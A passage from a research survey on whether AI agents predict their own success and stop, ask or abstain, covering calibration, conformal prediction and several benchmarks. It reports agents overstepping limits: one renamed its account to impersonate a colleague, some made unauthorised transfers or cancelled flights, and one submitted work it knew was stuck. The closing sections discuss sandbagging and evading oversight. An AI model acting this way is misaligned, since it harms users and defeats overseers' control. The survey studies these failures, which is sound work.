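In Shaikh's simulation, two decision rules used the same estimates, but the better rule reduced the combined penalty for computation and errors from about 0.195 to 0.151. Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration matters more than a smarter decision rule is therefore too strong. The bound also measures more than calibration. A program that gets 60% of its answers right would be calibrated if it gave every question a 60% chance, so Shaikh recommends training for a low Brier score instead of a low ECE. When 30% of the small model's failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell by nearly ten points and the program handed over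 fewer questions.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version with a constant threshold on 257 Python tasks. The small Qwen model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the program handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%. Compared with running the small model alone, waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took about 41% more tokens, whereas stopping early took about the same number. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although those from the larger model cost more.

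The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so nearly half of the failures would have remained even with perfect handovers. The test didn't include the changing threshold, which is the most original part of the method. The estimates improved as the answer grew, from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.76, so stopping early meant acting on weaker evidence. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds that, for a model that can stop partway through, the estimate that needs to be calibrated is the one it makes when it stops.

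### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Conformal prediction is another way to decide when to ask. The program keeps a set of plausible answers, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, instead of estimating one answer's chance of being right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave".

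A language model lists four possible actions for a robot, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If only one option passes a cut-off, the robot acts. If several do, it asks the person to choose. For example, if the model gives a plastic bowl 45% and a metal bowl 35%, both pass a cut-off of 20%, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The cut-off comes from $N$ example scenarios in which the researchers know the right action. They sort the probabilities that the model gave to the right actions from highest to lowest. If the acceptable failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the cut-off is the probability in position

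$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the cut-off is at position 341. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions, so the set will contain its right action with probability at least 341/401, or about 85%. Ren and colleagues adjust the cut-off slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

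The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities from the model. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method had to ask in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate, and without help the robot chose correctly in only 62%. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. It sometimes couldn't, so it completed only 76% of the tasks even with help.

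For tasks with several steps, the method is calibrated on whole sequences of actions, and each sequence is scored by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, which keeps small risks at each step from adding up. But the robot can need a lot of help. When one sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, it planned 76% of trials correctly and asked at least one question in 92% of them.

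The guarantee fails when deployment differs from the calibration data. If people at home give vaguer instructions than those in the examples, the right action may often fall below the cut-off. If a single wrong action then remains, the robot will carry it out without asking. Even when deployment matches the calibration data, the 85% is only an average over all scenarios, so a robot could reach it while failing every request that involves the microwave, if such requests are rare enough. Someone who wants more protection against fires than against misplaced blocks has to set a stricter target for the dangerous requests and calibrate them separately.

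### Unclear requests and forbidden actions

A high chance of doing a task correctly is little use if the agent has misunderstood the task. The agent with the quarterly report might be 95% sure that it can build either version of the table. If the user is equally likely to want fiscal or calendar quarters, the agent's chance of delivering the right version is 47.5%. Its estimate would include this uncertainty if the training labels reflected what users meant, as they did in the robot experiments. Labels from a fixed set of software tests usually don't reflect what the user meant.

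Whether an agent has permission to take a step is a separate question from whether the step will succeed. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent had administrator access to the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The renaming worked, so even a perfect estimate of its chance of success would not have stopped the agent. The developers would have needed a separate check that the task allowed changes to user accounts, and a rule that the agent must ask before making any change outside its permissions, however confident it is.

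## Whether agents stop when their own estimates say they should

An agent may continue when it should stop either because it overestimates its chance of success or because it fails to act on an estimate that is accurate enough. Better estimates would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### When the estimate is wrong

Barkan and colleagues tested how models' estimates relate to their decisions by offering them contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Each run had nine contracts in a row. For each, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, which stayed in the conversation for the later contracts. Hidden reasoning was off, as in the researchers' other test with single-step tasks.

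About half the tasks were within the model's ability, and the rest were beyond it. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to order solvable and unsolvable tasks in a run of nine, and the researchers used each of them once. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

A model that accepts everything breaks even, as does one that declines everything. Perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

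All the models were overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end of a run as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. The larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

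These gains came mostly from declining more contracts, since the models got only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model at first accepts every contract, then becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones. Its profit rises from zero to 20 cents per contract, even if it ranks the tasks as before. Declining at random would not have helped, because $a$ and $b$ would have fallen together. The overconfident models already had some useful information about which tasks they would fail, but their estimates were too high for them to act on it.

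Barkan and colleagues checked whether decisions followed the estimates by looking for a cut-off above which a model accepted and below which it declined, allowing the cut-off to vary with the model's profit so far. Such cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. A cut-off of 50% would maximize average profit, but the models used higher ones. For example, if a model with no profit yet accepts only above 70%, it weighs losing a dollar about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as heavily as gaining one.

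The researchers concluded that the decisions were close to rational and that the estimates were at fault. That is probably right for this experiment, but the test was easy to pass. If a model accepts nearly every contract, some cut-off will fit its decisions almost automatically. The models also wrote each estimate just before the decision, on the same line, which makes the two more likely to match. Agents usually don't write down a probability just before they act.

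### When the agent ignores its own judgment

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured agents' judgments separately from their actions. They gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that require combining two facts. In some runs the tool failed silently and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In others it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, so giving up immediately was not always right. The researchers asked for an agent's judgment of a result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking would not affect its actual work.

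Wherever the researchers recorded the agents' judgments of a failed tool's results, the agents called them useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and went on to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth judgment, it was right on 114 of the 284.

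A model that calls a result useless may still expect the next search to work, so the researchers also asked the smaller models to estimate their chance of being right if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering now at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. The estimates were often inaccurate, but the models rarely acted on them either way.

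Perhaps the agents didn't know that their searches were limited, or that leaving a question unanswered counted as wrong. Telling them both, and that they could answer from memory, did raise their success. To see what caused them to stop, Zhang and colleagues compared their behaviour at the same step after two different histories:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{last useless, an earlier one useful})$$

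The agent itself judges whether a result is useless or useful. An agent that stops at a fixed step or waits for the deadline has a $\Delta$ of zero, and one that stops because useless results have accumulated has a positive $\Delta$. The table gives the success rate in each condition, with $\Delta$ in brackets. The stopping rule was to answer after five useless results in a row.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
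|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19% (−0.11) | 26% (−0.02) | 45% (−0.06) | 51% (−0.07) |
| Prompt states the limit | 33% (−0.18) | 31% (−0.10) | 46% (−0.20) | 58% (0.00) |
| Prompt states the rule | 21% (−0.31) | 27% (+0.09) | 44% (−0.18) | 53% (+0.08) |
| Program enforces the rule | 24% (+0.33) | 33% (+0.37) | 47% (+0.33) | 57% (+0.33) |

When the prompt stated the action limit, the three smaller models mostly answered on the last allowed action. Doubling the limit moved these answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many calls to the failed tool but were right no more often. Waiting is reasonable if searches are free and the tool might recover, but wasteful if searches have a price. The smaller models still waited when the prompt set a price of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a right answer.

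After five useless results, the program around the agent enforces the rule by removing every option except answering. This makes $\Delta$ positive by design, so the change in success rate is more informative. Success rose for all four models in the table, and from 50% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A simple check of whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgment, at least when the failed tool returned unrelated text.

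Results for stronger models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its stopping partly on the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when a tool failed, but the gain across all conditions was about two percentage points and was not statistically significant on 100 questions.

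Turning on reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop far more often, but it did not improve when the model stopped. With a failed tool, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions, up from 11% without reasoning. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

The gap between judgment and action also appeared when the agents checked factual claims, and when the failed tool returned text that was on topic but unhelpful. The study is good evidence that an agent can judge correctly and still not act on its judgment. But most of the models were small, and real tools fail in messier ways, so the study doesn't show how often leading agents do this in ordinary work.

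### How often agents ask

To stop and ask a person, an agent also has to notice that something is missing and work out what to ask. Gulati and colleagues ran three models 100 times each on office tasks with missing information and gave them a way to ask the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. In the tests of delayed clarification described earlier, explaining an unclear goal had lost most of its value by that point.

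In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five details in each of 300 database and software tasks. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could discover most of these gaps only by starting work, and it couldn't guess the missing details. A simulated colleague would supply them if the agent asked a specific question. The table shows how often each model completed a task at least once in three attempts.

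| | Database, all details given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all details given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The agents failed a task if they missed any of its gaps, so their success rate fell more steeply than the share of gaps they found. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. In the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36%.

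Another language model classified the transcripts and found both kinds of failure. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from false assumptions, while Claude often did notice. In 45% of its failures in the alignment category, one of three, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A better estimate would help the GPT models more than Claude, which had already recognised the problem.

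Trinh and colleagues also found that models can learn to ask better questions. They trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under this scheme, a question had a positive expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model got a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. The trained model also completed more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of common gaps.

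An agent also has to ask about the missing facts that would change its plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, with some current facts hidden. An optimisation program identified which facts would change the best plan. In one task, an earlier return time for the first vehicle changed the plan, but a similar restriction on the second vehicle did not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

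Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user. After a faulty plan, the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an agent gains by asking.

Forcing an agent to ask questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with different backgrounds requested the same web tasks in their own words. Nine models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion on these requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

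The best evidence from real use is more encouraging, but it measures less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

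Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data don't show whether Claude asked questions on the tasks it would otherwise have got wrong. Complex tasks also involve more choices to ask about, so Claude could ask more questions on them even if it had no sense of its chances of success. Its decisions to stop matter more as users gain experience, because new users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%.

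### Harm through carelessness

An agent that carries on when it should stop can do damage even without a harmful aim. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. Each pair has an original task that the agent should do and a version with a single change, such as conflicting records or a missing tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the original tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the changed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

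Some tasks had problems that became apparent only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool's output had already shown the warning sign, and the agent carried on. Some of these agents may have overlooked or misunderstood the warning, but others clearly understood it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then made unauthorised $500 transfers. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

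Models declined or asked about as often in tasks that involved changing data (63%) as in tasks that required only a report (62%). In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

Accurate self-prediction would not be enough to prevent such actions, because the agent must also give the possible loss its proper weight. Take the earlier example with a threshold of 97%, in which a success is worth 10, a failure loses 190, asking costs 6 and help always works. Now suppose that training has taught the agent to value success and avoid interruptions, but to ignore losses. It will ask only below

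$$1 - \frac{6}{10} = 40\%$$

and will go ahead with a 90% chance of success, even if that estimate is exactly right.

Scoring agents only on completed tasks could encourage this disregard for losses. In the runs by Li and colleagues, some users asked the agent to stop at a draft or wait for a review. When agents complied, the automatic check counted the task as a failure. This accounted for 11.2% of the cases in which agents scored lower than they had with the original request. If developers used such a score as a reward, they would train agents to ignore these requests.

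Models do take losses into account in some settings. In the contract experiment, where the prompt stated the penalty and warned about overconfidence, they were cautious relative to their own estimates. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the agent often had to infer the loss from a mistake. Models may give more weight to losses stated in the prompt, though no experiment here compares the two directly. Stating the losses doesn't reliably make models account for them, since most of the smaller search agents ignored the price of a call.

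### Foresight in a harmful agent

Accurate self-prediction can also make a harmful agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step may reveal the attack, so an agent that can foresee failure is more useful to the attacker. Foreseeing failure would also help an agent trying to evade human oversight, if a failed attempt would expose it.

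Suppose such an agent has 100 opportunities, with a 90% chance of success on ten and a 20% chance on the rest, and that an attempt is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the agent believes that every attempt will succeed, it will try them all, and on average 73 will fail. If it knows only its average chance, 27%, it will try none. If it can tell the opportunities apart, it will try the ten good ones and fail about once. Good calibration alone would therefore stop this agent from acting at all, and it would also need good discrimination to choose which attempts to make.

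Barkan and colleagues make a related point about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. An agent aiming for 50 out of 100 has to predict which questions it can answer correctly. If it deliberately fails 50 questions and gets only 70% of the others right, it will score about 35, which evaluators might notice. The researchers concluded that overconfidence limited these risks in the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, but warned that calibration could improve quickly.

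Keeping the predictor outside the agent might avoid part of this trade-off. In the search experiments, the surrounding program could force the agent to stop based on a simple check of the results, without making the agent better at predicting its own success. That would help with careless agents, but a harmful agent might still learn from experience to predict its failures, as some models partly learned to decline contracts they would have failed.
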